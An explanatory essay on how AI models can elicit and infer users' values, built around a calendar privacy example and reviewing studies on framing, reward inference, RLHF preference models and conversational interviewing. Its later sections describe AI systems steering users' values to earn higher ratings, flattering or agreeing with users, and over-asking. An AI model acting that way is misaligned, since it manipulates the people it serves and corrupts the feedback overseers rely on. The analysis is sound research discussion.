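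Someone can pass every consistency check and still be misunderstood. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of two raters, one who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may be consistent, but averaging their ratings would mix answers to two different questions.

### A cheap schedule

For paid raters, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. Repeating 5 per cent adds $250 to a job costing $5,000. The researchers say each person needs 15 to 20 repeats for a reliable consistency score. Screening people in advance is a poor substitute, since traits such as age, education and politics barely predicted who would be inconsistent.

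A calendar user will never answer 15 repeated questions about privacy, so an assistant has to spend its checks where they matter most:

1. On every question, randomise the order of the options and include "I have no view on this". Neither adds a question.
2. Before acting on an answer that would be hard to undo, ask once more in different words, show both options, and have the user choose again.
3. If the two answers disagree, ask what the user expects each setting to do. A misreading is the easiest problem to fix, so it is worth ruling out first.
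4. Repeat about one answer in 20 a few weeks later, ideally when the user is already looking at the setting.

The last step reveals little about one user, but a developer can pool the results to find out which questions people have views on. If 90 per cent of users repeat their answer about location, Converse's model implies that 80 per cent have a fixed view and only one in nine matching pairs of answers is a guess. If only 65 per cent repeat it, more than half of the matching pairs are guesses, and the assistant should ask that question differently or not at all. Real users won't divide neatly into those with fixed views and those who guess at random, but comparing questions this way is still useful.

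### When there is no settled view

A pollster can leave people without opinions out of the results, as Converse recommended, but an assistant has only one user, whose calendar must have some setting even if the user has no opinion about it.

The AI can leave the question open if the decision can wait. The user might enter bookings by hand for a month and find out how tedious it is, which would prepare them to answer better than any description could. The calendar still needs some setting in the meantime, so leaving the question open also requires a default.

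A safe default is one the user can easily reverse, which here means keeping the data on the phone. The user doesn't have to think about it, and it rules out the worst mistake. But somebody has to decide what counts as safe, and 20 minutes of typing that would only annoy most users is a serious obstacle to someone with an injured hand. Many people also never change a default, so if the assistant treats a year of silence as evidence that the user values privacy, it mistakes its own choice for the user's. It should record the setting as a default and raise the matter again when something changes.

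The remaining option is to help the user form a view. *Value Elicitation* (Fischhoff, 1991) describes a range of assumptions an asker can make. At one extreme, people already know what they want on any question. At the other, they have only a few basic values and have to work out what these imply for the case in front of them. People are more likely to have ready-made views on familiar topics that affect them personally and that they have had a chance to discuss.

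There is good reason to run the checks before offering help. An asker who wrongly assumes that people have a view will record meaningless answers, and help offered to people who had already made up their minds may push new ideas on them.

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, criticised surveys that ask what people would pay for something like cleaner water, and proposed using decision analysis to help people construct values. They thought survey designers should work as architects who help to build a value, not as archaeologists digging for one. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) extended the comparison with a "building code" of standards for constructing preferences well. The standards cover the whole process, from describing the options properly to making trade-offs explicit and checking the result.

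For the donor, this might mean listing what a donation could achieve at home and abroad, then weighing those improvements against each other with stated ranges. The assistant would calculate the percentage those weights imply and compare it with the donor's first instinct. If the weights imply 35 per cent and the instinct was 15, the donor can revise either one.

People seem willing to reconcile conflicting answers about their values. *Eliciting public values for complex policy decisions* describes two forums on long-term energy policy in West Germany. The values participants expressed informally conflicted substantially with those from the formal method, and participants were eager to resolve the inconsistencies. Their eagerness doesn't show that the values they ended up with were better, and few people would give a calendar setting as much attention as national energy policy.

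### When help becomes steering

An assistant that helps someone form a view decides which considerations to mention, in what order and in how much detail. It can therefore produce the view it then claims to serve. The assistant may have an interest in what the person decides, for example if its maker profits from location data. Even without such an interest, it might perform well by encouraging preferences that are easy to satisfy.

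The philosopher Douglas MacLean raised a version of this worry about doctors in 1991. According to Slovic, he argued that if patients form preferences while a doctor is explaining the options, the doctor helps create the wishes that are supposed to guide the treatment. MacLean thought doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but he offered no simple rules for doing so.

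No question is neutral. Even a one-line privacy question with no help influences the user through what it happens to mention, and a deliberate process at least makes its influence visible. But this doesn't show that more influence is harmless, because twenty minutes of guided discussion can change someone's view much more than one line of text can.

A better reply is to judge the process instead of the answer. Slovic describes decision analysis as a way of constructing preferences that should be transparent, logical and free of arbitrariness. The assistant could test part of this by discussing local needs first with a randomly chosen half of its donors and foreign needs first with the other half. If one group sends 15 per cent of its money abroad and the other sends 35, the order affects where much of the money goes. If both groups send 25 per cent, the order probably has little effect, although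 both versions might leave out the same consideration.

Asking donors whether they felt pushed would be much less informative. If people can defend a choice they never made, they may also defend a view an assistant led them to and sincerely consider it their own.

Some users should not get this help. Decision Research's *Choices and Preferences* describes Robin Gregory's work on distinguishing difficult trade-offs, where decision aids may help, from taboo ones, where others must respect a refusal. A user who says, "I don't know how to compare privacy with typing", may welcome help, but one who says, "I won't put a price on my privacy", has already given a clear answer. The assistant should then keep the data on the phone and stop asking how many minutes their privacy is worth.

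## Turning answers into an estimate of what someone values

Some users refuse to trade privacy for less typing, but most will answer. The assistant then has to combine their answers into an estimate of what they value. Asking more questions reduces some errors in that estimate but not others.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose a user slightly prefers to keep location data private, and would answer "private" 60 per cent of the time if the assistant asked about many different apps in neutral words. The calculations are easier in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. This user's log-odds of answering "private" are ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4. In the logistic response model, the log-odds equal β times the difference in value, so a positive figure means the user prefers privacy.

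The "share" answers are random error, and they average out over many questions. Now suppose that every question mentions missed flights, and that this frame lowers the user's log-odds by 1.0, to −0.6, so the user answers "private" only 35 per cent of the time. The table shows the probability an assistant would assign to the user preferring privacy if it starts out undecided, ignores the frame and gets answers in roughly these proportions.

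| Questions asked | Neutral wording (60% "private") | Slanted wording (35% "private") |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73% | 18% |
| 50 | 92% | 2% |
| 100 | 97.5% | 0.2% |

More questions make the assistant more confident in both columns, but with the slanted wording it becomes more confident in the wrong answer. The assistant can't detect this problem from the answers, because someone who mildly preferred sharing would answer a neutral question the same way. Estimating β from the answers, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tries with simulated people who are short-sighted or over-optimistic, can make the assistant less confident. But no positive β makes a majority of "share" answers evidence for privacy.

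The assistant could instead ask half the questions in a second frame and average the two sets of log-odds, though whether this works depends on the frames.

| Shifts caused by the two frames | "Private" answers | Log-odds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 and −1.0 | 80% and 35% | 1.4 and −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0 and −1.0 | 60% and 35% | 0.4 and −0.6 | −0.1 |

Averaging the log-odds from two opposite frames cancels their effects and recovers the true value of 0.4. Averaging the percentages instead gives 58 per cent, or log-odds of 0.32, because percentages are compressed near 0 and 100. If one frame is neutral and the other is slanted, the average has the wrong sign.

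Randomising the wording shows the assistant how far apart two frames are, but not where neutral lies. If it sees 60 per cent under one frame and 35 per cent under the other, it knows that they differ by 1.0 in log-odds. The user's true log-odds are 0.4 if the first frame is neutral, −0.6 if the second is, and −0.1 if the two frames shift the answer equally in opposite directions. Each observed figure is the user's value plus an unknown shift, so two frames give two equations with three unknowns. A third frame would add another equation but also another unknown.

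### Why behaviour alone is not enough

This is a small case of a general result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns what the person wants into what they do, including all of their biases. They ask whether a robot could work out the two parts if it already knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, so that watching for longer couldn't help.

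A robot can't work out what a person values from their behaviour alone, because it would also need to know their planner, the process that turns what they want into what they do. Any reward function fits the behaviour if it is paired with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. The robot also can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

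The natural reply is that the robot should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together, and find that it favours absurd explanations. For a user who always taps "share", three of the simplest would be:

- The user wants nothing and taps "share" regardless.
- The user wants exactly what they do at every step, and never makes a mistake.
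- The user wants the opposite of what they do at every step, and always gets it wrong.

All three explanations are about as short as possible, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. An explanation that people would find reasonable also has to describe the biases. In the experiment with social security numbers, for example, it would have to explain why the anchor seemed to affect the price of chocolate more than the price of wine. Reversing both the values and the planner in any such explanation, however good, gives another of almost the same length.

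The argument holds only for "reasonable" programming languages, a term with no settled definition. The claim that sensible explanations are longer is also a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments. But the simpler result, that behaviour fits any values, does not depend on either assumption.

Asking the user directly doesn't solve the problem, because an answer is also behaviour. "I want my data kept private" is consistent with a user who wants the reverse and always misspeaks. Nobody would take that explanation seriously, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share assumptions about one another that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them will be enough. In the calendar example, the assistant can reach a definite estimate by assuming that the two frames bias the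 user equally in opposite directions, but the estimate is only as good as that assumption.

### Borrowing the size of a bias from experiments

Psychologists have measured many biases, so an assistant could subtract a bias's usual effect from someone's answers. Suppose earlier research suggests that mentioning missed flights lowers the log-odds of "private" by 1.0. If the assistant observes log-odds of −0.6, it adds 1.0 and gets 0.4.

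But the usual effect is an average, and users differ. If this user's own shift were only −0.2, they would answer "private" 55 per cent of the time, and the same correction would put their log-odds at 1.2, three times the true value. A careful assistant would include that variation in its uncertainty. If shifts vary between users with a standard deviation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of answers at 35 per cent leaves an estimate of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The probability that the user prefers privacy is then 79 per cent, and more questions in the same frame will not raise it.

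A more basic problem with the −1.0 is that it depends on somebody's decision about which wording is neutral. An experiment that compares two wordings measures only the difference between them. The decision matters less if a developer uses similar wordings or describes both sides of each option, as in DeKay's experiment. If no reasonable wording moves the log-odds by more than 0.3, a preference of 0.4 keeps its sign under all of them.

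Simulations suggest that some model of a person's bias is much better than none. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares inference that uses the correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with inference that always assumes random error. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself, which sometimes improved it. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because they cannot "see" a larger one further away. A robot that assumes only random error concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the larger one.

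It is less clear how exact the model has to be. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can produce a large error in the inferred reward. But in its experiments, the inferred rewards improved steadily as the model got closer to how people behaved. The proof describes a worst case and the experiments cover a handful of environments, so a designer can expect better models to help but can't be sure they will.

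A system could also learn the bias from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested this on simulated people with five kinds of bias. Both of its learning methods did better overall than assuming that everyone was perfectly rational or that everyone made random errors. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, who note that this kind of learning also needs assumptions, such as that people are close to rational or that the system can practise on people whose rewards it knows. The second is easy to arrange in a simulation, but nobody has a set of real users whose true values about privacy are known.

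### Working out what the person was choosing between

A person sometimes seems biased only because the observer is wrong about what their options were. Jeon and colleagues propose a method for avoiding this mistake, which they call reward-rational choice. The designer lists the options the person had, including any that nobody mentioned, then links each one to what the AI would do as a result, a step called grounding. The logistic formula then applies as usual.

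An answer's meaning can depend on what else the person could have said. The instruction "Do not go into the water" is consistent with a robot standing still. But someone who wanted the robot to stand still could have said so, and a robot that considers that alternative will infer that it should go around the water. The type of response is also informative. A user who turns the assistant off when they could have corrected one setting probably objects to more than that setting.

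A permission screen might have two buttons, "Allow" and "Manage settings", with the private setting several menus behind the second. The assistant again starts with a 30 per cent probability that the user is guarded. If getting through the menus takes 3 units of effort, more than the 2 units a guarded user gains from privacy, a guarded user would tap "Allow" 73 per cent of the time and an easygoing user 99 per cent. When the user taps "Allow", the probability should therefore fall only to 24 per cent, because most guarded users would tap it too. If the assistant treated the tap as a plain "share" answer, the probability would fall to about 5 per cent, as before.

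The recipe requires the designer to guess the unmentioned options. Jeon and colleagues warn that this is risky, because a robot with the wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. The formula also still has no term for wording. The designer can update the list of options if a frame changes what users think the options are, but the formula can't represent a frame that only makes missed flights more vivid.

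The way they combine evidence makes this worse. They multiply the probabilities of all the person's responses, as if each were independent once the reward is known. But a hundred answers to questions that all mention missed flights share one shift, so they are not independent. The assistant in the first table got to 0.2 per cent by multiplying them as if they were.

### Keeping only what holds in every frame

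Economists face the same problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) compares options using people's choices, without guessing at hidden values. It counts one option as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available, however the choice is framed. When choices conflict, it leaves the options unranked. The resulting comparisons never form a cycle, so an analyst can safely use them to rank options, and they never contradict a choice the person makes consistently.

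The analyst must decide which features of a situation are frames and which are part of the options. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that the person hands the decision to someone else. A car's colour stays the same whoever picks it, so colour is part of the option. The order in which a salesman mentioned the cars affects only the person choosing, so it is a frame. This test suits an assistant well because its job is to act on someone's behalf. If a company keeps location data for 90 days, that period is part of the option, while the default setting and any number the user has just seen are frames.

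Real answers contain random error, so "never" is too strict for an assistant. It might instead require that the user lean the same way in every frame. With shifts of +1.0 and −1.0, a user whose true log-odds are 3 will answer "private" 98 per cent of the time in one frame and 88 per cent in the other, so the assistant can act on that preference. The user at 0.4 leans towards "private" in one frame and away from it in the other, so the assistant learns only that the preference is weak enough for the wording to reverse it.

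Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, object that the method reveals nothing about the people whom frames affect, the ones a designer most needs to understand. An analyst also usually sees each person in only one frame, so can't tell who is consistent. They show how to learn something about the group anyway, using data sharing as an example. Suppose 40 per cent of customers share their data when they have to opt in, and 65 per cent when they have to opt out.

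If a default only ever pulls people towards itself, the 40 per cent who opted in would also have shared under the other policy. Likewise, the 35 per cent who opted out would have kept their data private under either. The remaining 25 per cent go along with the default. Among people with a consistent preference, the share who prefer sharing is therefore:

40 / (40 + 35) = 53 per cent

For the whole population, the figure could be anything from 40 to 65 per cent, depending on what the other 25 per cent want. We can't safely assume that they resemble everyone else. When Goldin and Reck applied the method to pension enrolment, employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they wanted the pension. If some people react against defaults, we can conclude even less, because a majority may prefer one option even though a majority picks the other under every policy anyone has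 tried.

Both methods also assume that a consistent choice is correct, so neither can detect a consistent misreading. An assistant can use Bernheim and Rangel's rule to find decisions where wording doesn't matter, but it needs other ways to detect misreadings and settle close cases.

### Changing how people answer

All of these methods are meant to fit the model to the person. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead changed the instructions and the question to try to make people's answers fit the model.

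Participants learned a delivery game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. They lost 1 point per move and gained 1 per coin and 50 for reaching the destination. They then compared pairs of short paths. Two main theories describe how people make such comparisons. In the partial return model, which most RLHF systems assume, people prefer the path that earned more points. In the regret model, they prefer the path that came closer to the best possible play.

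Suppose the vehicle starts seven moves from its destination. One path spends three moves going the wrong way and collects two coins, for a partial return of −1. Another spends three moves heading straight there, for a partial return of −3. The first path scores higher so far, but it leaves the vehicle ten moves away, where it can finish with only 39 points. After the second path, it can still finish with 43. A person who judges by regret will therefore prefer the second path.

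Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried several ways to push people towards each model. In one experiment, with 39 to 43 people in each group, they displayed the relevant figure beside each path without telling anyone to use it. In others, with nine or ten people in each group, they either taught people to calculate the figure and judge by it or changed only the wording of the question. The table shows how often people picked the path that the target model favours.

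| Intervention | Target model | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the figure | Partial return | 49% | 75% |
| | Regret | 56% | 76% |
| Teach the rule | Partial return | 54% | 76% |
| | Regret | 69% | 75% |
| Teach the rule, then switch to a new game | Partial return | 60% | 86% |
| | Regret | 73% | 73% |
| Change the question | Partial return | 55% | 65% |
| | Regret | 70% | 69% |

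Displaying the figure worked for both the partial return and regret models, but it requires knowing the reward function, which RLHF is meant to estimate. Teaching people the rule worked for both models in the same game. In a new game it worked only for partial return, possibly because regret is harder to calculate. People who had learned the regret rule found it harder to stay focused and rated themselves worse at working out the figure.

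The reworded questions are the most relevant to an assistant. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards partial return, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference. In another version of the game, where tunnels sent the vehicle to a random place, a question meant to favour a third model instead moved answers significantly towards regret. Rewording a question to get one kind of answer may therefore produce a different kind.

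Every experiment but the first had very small groups. The statistical tests also count each answer as separate evidence, although nine or ten people gave several hundred of them, so the smaller effects are less certain than they look.

Closer agreement with the model usually led to a better learned reward function. But although people who had learned the partial return rule followed it well, the reward functions learned from their answers often performed badly. The paths had been picked at random, and too few of the comparisons were between a path that reached the destination and one that did not. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of that kind improved the results, so the choice of questions matters as well as the form of the answers.

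Even without any intervention, people's answers fitted regret much better than partial return, by 10 to 15 percentage points in the smaller experiments, so it may be easier to change the model of how people judge than to change how they judge. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They argue that someone judging an unfinished piece of reasoning imagines where it will lead and what could have been done instead. Training language models on that assumption gave consistent gains on tests of mathematical reasoning and on human preference data. The drawback is that a person's preference between two unfinished attempts may depend on how they expect each one to end, which is another unobserved quantity.

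### When training becomes manipulation

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues maintain that their methods change how people express their values without changing the values. Their experiments can't really test this, because they assigned the values. Everyone was playing for the same points, so the training had no private view of sheep or coins to alter.

One concern is that people may follow a rule they only partly agree with. In a survey afterwards, people who had learned the regret rule rated their agreement with it at 6.3 on average, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Those who had learned the partial return rule averaged only 4.2, yet they followed it about three-quarters of the time. The researchers had also changed the question for this group, asking which path had the highest score so far instead of which path they preferred. Answering that is closer to doing arithmetic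 than to stating a preference, so a learning system that treats the answers as preferences will learn the rule people were taught.

The equivalent for the calendar would be to teach users that the better setting is the one that saves more typing this week, and then ask them which setting that is. Their answers would be consistent and easy to model, but they would leave out every later harm, such as a leak of location records next year. Partial return has this fault because it ignores whatever happens after the path ends.

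Some training is harmless, or at least much less risky. Teaching users to consider the range before giving a weight changes their answers, but a guarded user and an easygoing user can both follow it and still disagree. A rule such as "judge only by this week" favours one of them. A fair test of an instruction is therefore whether people with opposite values could both accept it as a better way of saying what they want. The user should also know what the instruction is for and be free to ignore it.

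A developer can't tell from behaviour alone whether training has gone too far. Suppose a developer trained a random half of users and, a month later, asked everyone a plain question about a different app. If the trained users answered differently, the training might have changed their values or helped them express values they already had. By Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the answers would fit either explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann define manipulation as pushing people into situations where they act badly by the standard of their own reward function, but the developer would need to know that reward function already to apply the definition.

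### When questions change what people value

So far we have assumed that the user already has values of some kind, which a question can distort. If the user instead forms a preference while answering, the assistant has a reason to prefer some questions to others that is unrelated to learning what the user values.

Suppose users rate the assistant after it has set up their calendar. Those who wanted convenience give it 9 out of 10 on average, while those who wanted privacy give it 6 because they still have to type. Many users start out undecided, and the assistant can open with either of two questions. If it asks about a record of everywhere they go, 70 per cent of these undecided users end up wanting privacy, compared with 30 per cent if it asks about missed flights.

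| Opening question | End up wanting privacy | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| A record of everywhere you go | 70% | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.9 |
| Missed flights | 30% | 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 9 = 8.1 |

Training on these ratings will favour the question about flights, even if nobody intends it to. The users who answer that question may be sincerely pleased with the result. Scoring the assistant on how well it predicts users' later choices creates a similar incentive, because a question that leads nearly everyone to the same view makes their choices easy to predict.

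Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this incentive mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extend the standard model of sequential decisions so that the person's reward function can change over time, partly because of what the AI does. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He objects to the first one, so the AI loses 100 points, but seeing it makes him a believer, and the AI gains 100 points for each one after that. An AI that maximises the total of Bob's approval at each step will convert him, because it breaks even after two steps and is ahead after three.

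Limiting the AI to planning one or two steps ahead makes converting Bob not worthwhile, but it doesn't prevent every kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues show that some kinds bring an immediate reward. Clickbait, for example, wins a click now and loses the reader's trust later. A longer horizon helps in such cases because the AI can take the later loss into account. A single leading question is more like clickbait, because it can change the answer before the assistant has made any plan.

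Carroll and colleagues then compare eight objectives that an AI might pursue when a person's values can change.

| Whose judgement the AI tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Ignores everything they wanted before |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in old values, or make the later person miserable |
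| That of the person they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping them to improve on that |
| The person's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often allows only doing nothing |
| The person's now, ignoring the future | Some influence works at once, and the AI is less capable |
| That of one "correct" version of the person | Somebody has to decide which version is correct |
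| That of every version, none of them worse off than without the AI | Often allows only doing nothing |

They compare standard RLHF for language models to the second row, because annotators judge a response after it may already have persuaded them. They suggest that this may be why such models flatter people. The calendar assistant is also rated after it may have persuaded the person rating it.

The obvious remedy, satisfying the person as they were at the start, can fail. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he hates it once he becomes one. An AI that kept serving his original ambition would keep him writing. An assistant that learns by asking also faces a more basic obstacle, because it doesn't know what the user wanted at the start until it has asked, and the question may already have changed the answer.

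The last row of the table resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule, but applied to the different people a user might become instead of to different frames. It has the same drawback. Because sharing location data would leave the guarded version of the calendar user worse off than having no assistant, the assistant could never turn sharing on, even for someone very likely to stay easygoing.

Carroll and colleagues use deliberately tiny examples with no human participants, and they assume that the AI knows exactly how its actions change people. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which of a person's past or future selves should count.

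A developer can at least remove the most direct incentive. People rather than the training process should word sensitive questions, and ratings given after setup should not influence which question the assistant asks first. The developer can also measure how much the choice of questions matters by giving a random sample of users randomly chosen questions. If 45 per cent of those users end up sharing their location, compared with 60 per cent of users whose questions the assistant chose, the assistant's questions are moving people towards sharing. The developer should find out why before letting it ask any more.

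## Questioning people in conversation

A developer can test a question on two random groups of users only if it is written before the conversation starts. An assistant built on a language model usually writes its questions as it goes, so a user may get wording that nobody has tested and nobody will use again. But the assistant can also follow up on an answer that no designer expected.

Unlike a form, an AI can restate a user's answer in its own words ("So privacy matters a lot to you?") and respond warmly. Both invite the user to agree, and chatbots already tend to agree with their users.

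### Letting the model write the questions

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in questioning people in conversation, which later work often builds on. In its method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), GPT-4 talked to someone about a topic, then used the transcript to predict that person's decisions. In three versions of the method, GPT-4 made up specific cases for the person to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open questions.

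The 388 participants each spent five minutes on one of three topics: which online articles they would read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Some talked to GPT-4 about their preferences, while others wrote a paragraph about them. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and the researchers measured how much probability GPT-4 had given to each person's answers.

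The conversations improved the predictions on all three topics, but for email addresses only the made-up cases produced a statistically significant improvement. On a measure that also rewards speed, GATE beat the written paragraphs in seven of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on every topic, but the study was too small to rule out chance on the bread question, the only one about moral values.

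The paragraphs did badly partly because people leave things out when they describe their preferences from scratch. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. Seeing a specific case can remind people of an exception they would not have thought to mention.

The transcripts also show the risk of unplanned wording. GPT-4 asked one participant about the role of societal systems in creating situations where someone might feel compelled to steal bread. The question presupposes that societal systems play such a role, so a person who thinks theft is simply wrong has to reject the premise before answering. A survey designer would probably notice this problem in a pilot, but questions that a model writes mid-conversation are not piloted.

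To check whether the conversations had changed people's minds, Li and colleagues compared the share of "yes" answers on each test case between people who had talked to GPT-4 and people who had written a paragraph. They saw no effect. This is mildly reassuring, but with 20 to 30 people for each combination of topic and method, chance alone could produce a gap of more than 20 percentage points on a single case. Changes in opposite directions would also cancel out.

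### Training a model to ask

GPT-4's only guidance on how to ask questions was a prompt. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model to ask them. They started with written profiles of people's taste in films. A language model ordered the facts in each profile from general (favourite genres) to specific (favourite directors) and wrote a question that would reveal each fact. The researchers then deleted the facts one at a time, starting with the most specific, and trained the smaller model to use the remaining facts to ask for the next missing one.

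The trained model learned to ask about genres and eras first and about humour and special effects last. After up to ten questions, the profiles it rebuilt were closer to the originals, scoring 0.68 instead of 0.4 on a standard measure of text overlap. It also repeated itself less when its notes included both questions and answers. An assistant that asks about values has another reason to record its questions, because without them it can't allow for the effect of their wording on the answers.

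The model was talking to a simulated user that looked up each answer in the profile and stated no preference if it found nothing. A real person might feel obliged to have an opinion. Asking general questions before specific ones could also influence real people's answers, since a user who has just said that privacy matters may want to sound consistent when asked about the calendar.

*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic discover what a user wants. The models answered questions in mathematics, science, medicine and social reasoning for simulated users with hidden preferences about the explanation, such as how much jargon or reassurance it should contain. Before answering, a model could ask the user up to five questions. The benchmark had 10,000 scenarios across ten tasks, and the researchers compared each model's personalised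 answers with the generic ones it gave without asking anything.

In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task (29.0 per cent), the personalised answers suited the users worse than the generic ones. Li and colleagues think the models over-corrected, changing things that were already fine. The calendar assistant would make this mistake if it responded to "keep my location private" by turning off email reminders as well.

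The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and conversations with more questions generally ended in better answers (a correlation of 0.445). But when the researchers fixed the number of questions, asking more improved results in social reasoning and worsened them in mathematics and science. The models are also old now. More recently, as described earlier, GPT-6 Astra made nearly all its errors on a set of planning puzzles by asking or proposing a compromise when it should have acted.

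PrefDisco covers how people like things explained, not what they value, and it doesn't test whether a model agrees with users to please them. Its users were also simulated. In the GATE study, language models imitated people well on the topics of articles and email addresses, but not on stealing bread. Good results with simulated users are therefore weak evidence that a model can ask real people about their values.

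### Interviewing people about what matters to them

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics. Each participant chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion, and said what the chatbot should consider in its reply.

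People often begin with a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder". GPT-4 had four ways to get past one:

- asking what the person pays attention to when they make a choice based on this value
- asking what good thing the rule is there to protect
- asking about a time when they lived by the value
- asking about someone they admire for it, and what that person would pay attention to

All four lead to what someone pays attention to when choosing, because the researchers define a value that way. They exclude merely practical considerations. If you are choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend, you will check that it is open, but only your wish for somewhere intimate counts as a value.

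GPT-4 then wrote a "values card" with a title and a short list of these points, and the participant edited it until they were satisfied. Participants also read three stories by GPT-4 in which someone moves from one card's value to another's, and said whether that person had become wiser. Where most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The result was a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, which counts chains of arrows as well as direct ones.

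About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and as many thought their value had a fair place on the graph. But these figures measure satisfaction. Research on choice blindness suggests that people may approve a card that misstates their view, and a values card also makes almost anyone sound thoughtful.

Participants also saw a mixture of cards and picked those they thought would be wise to apply to their chosen request. They picked 38.2 per cent of the cards written for that request and 38.3 per cent of the cards written for the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply beyond the situation they came from. This result, too, could mean that the cards are agreeable enough for people to approve of them in any situation.

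The stories are a more serious problem, because the prompts told GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that they don't know by how much. They could test this by telling each story in both directions. If 70 per cent of one group think moving from A to B made someone wiser, and 70 per cent of another group think the same about moving from B to A, the votes reflect the storytelling.

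The graph is of little use to a calendar assistant, which serves one person and doesn't need to rank that person's values against everyone else's. The interview strategies are more useful, especially asking about a real occasion.

### AI and human interviewers compared

In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) took their interviewing rules from sociology. Their interviewer, which runs on GPT-4o, asks everyone interviewed on a topic the same opening question and writes the rest itself. They instruct it to ask open questions, ask for concrete events, avoid assuming that the person holds any particular view, and never suggest an answer or even a broad theme. They also instruct it to ask only one question per message, but they found that models could not follow this rule consistently.

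Doctoral students in sociology graded 20 of its transcripts, twice each, against what a human expert could have done in a text chat. The average grade was 2.95 out of 5, where 3 meant an average expert, and no transcript got a 5. The researchers then ran interviews in four formats, with doctoral students or recent graduates as the human interviewers. Eight other students graded the transcripts without being told which format each came from.

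| Interviewer | Compared with an expert using text chat | Compared with an expert face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Human, text chat | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| AI, text chat | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Each average comes from 15 to 17 grades and has a standard error of about 0.3, so the AI's lead over humans in text chat could easily be due to chance. The table does suggest that typing is a handicap, whether a human or an AI is asking the questions.

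The students graded the interviewer's skill, but a skilful interviewer can still lead people. Geiecke and Jaravel mention two studies that come closer to testing the answers. Chopra and Haaland (2024) found that what people told an AI interviewer about investing predicted their choices in a survey eight months later. Cuevas and colleagues (2025) compared an AI interviewer that adapted its follow-ups to people's answers with one that asked the same follow-ups whatever people said. People were more satisfied with the adaptive version, but their answers were no richer on several measures. If that holds up, a designer loses little by using fixed follow-ups, which can at least be piloted.

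People may be franker with software. A week before the 2024 French legislative election, Geiecke and Jaravel used an AI to interview 422 voters, and some of those who preferred it to a human said it was non-judgmental. Feeling unjudged may well make people more honest about how they vote, but it may not have the same effect when the question is about sharing data, because the user could reasonably think the software serves whoever wants the data.

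### Anthropic's interviews with 80,508 users

The largest study of this kind comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In December 2025, it introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that works with human researchers to plan interviews, conducts them, and helps analyse the results (Anthropic, 2025). After testing it on 1,250 professionals, Anthropic invited Claude users to a 10–15 minute interview about what they wanted from AI. The invitation was open for a week to people who had signed up at least two weeks earlier. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people took part, from 159 countries and in 70 languages.

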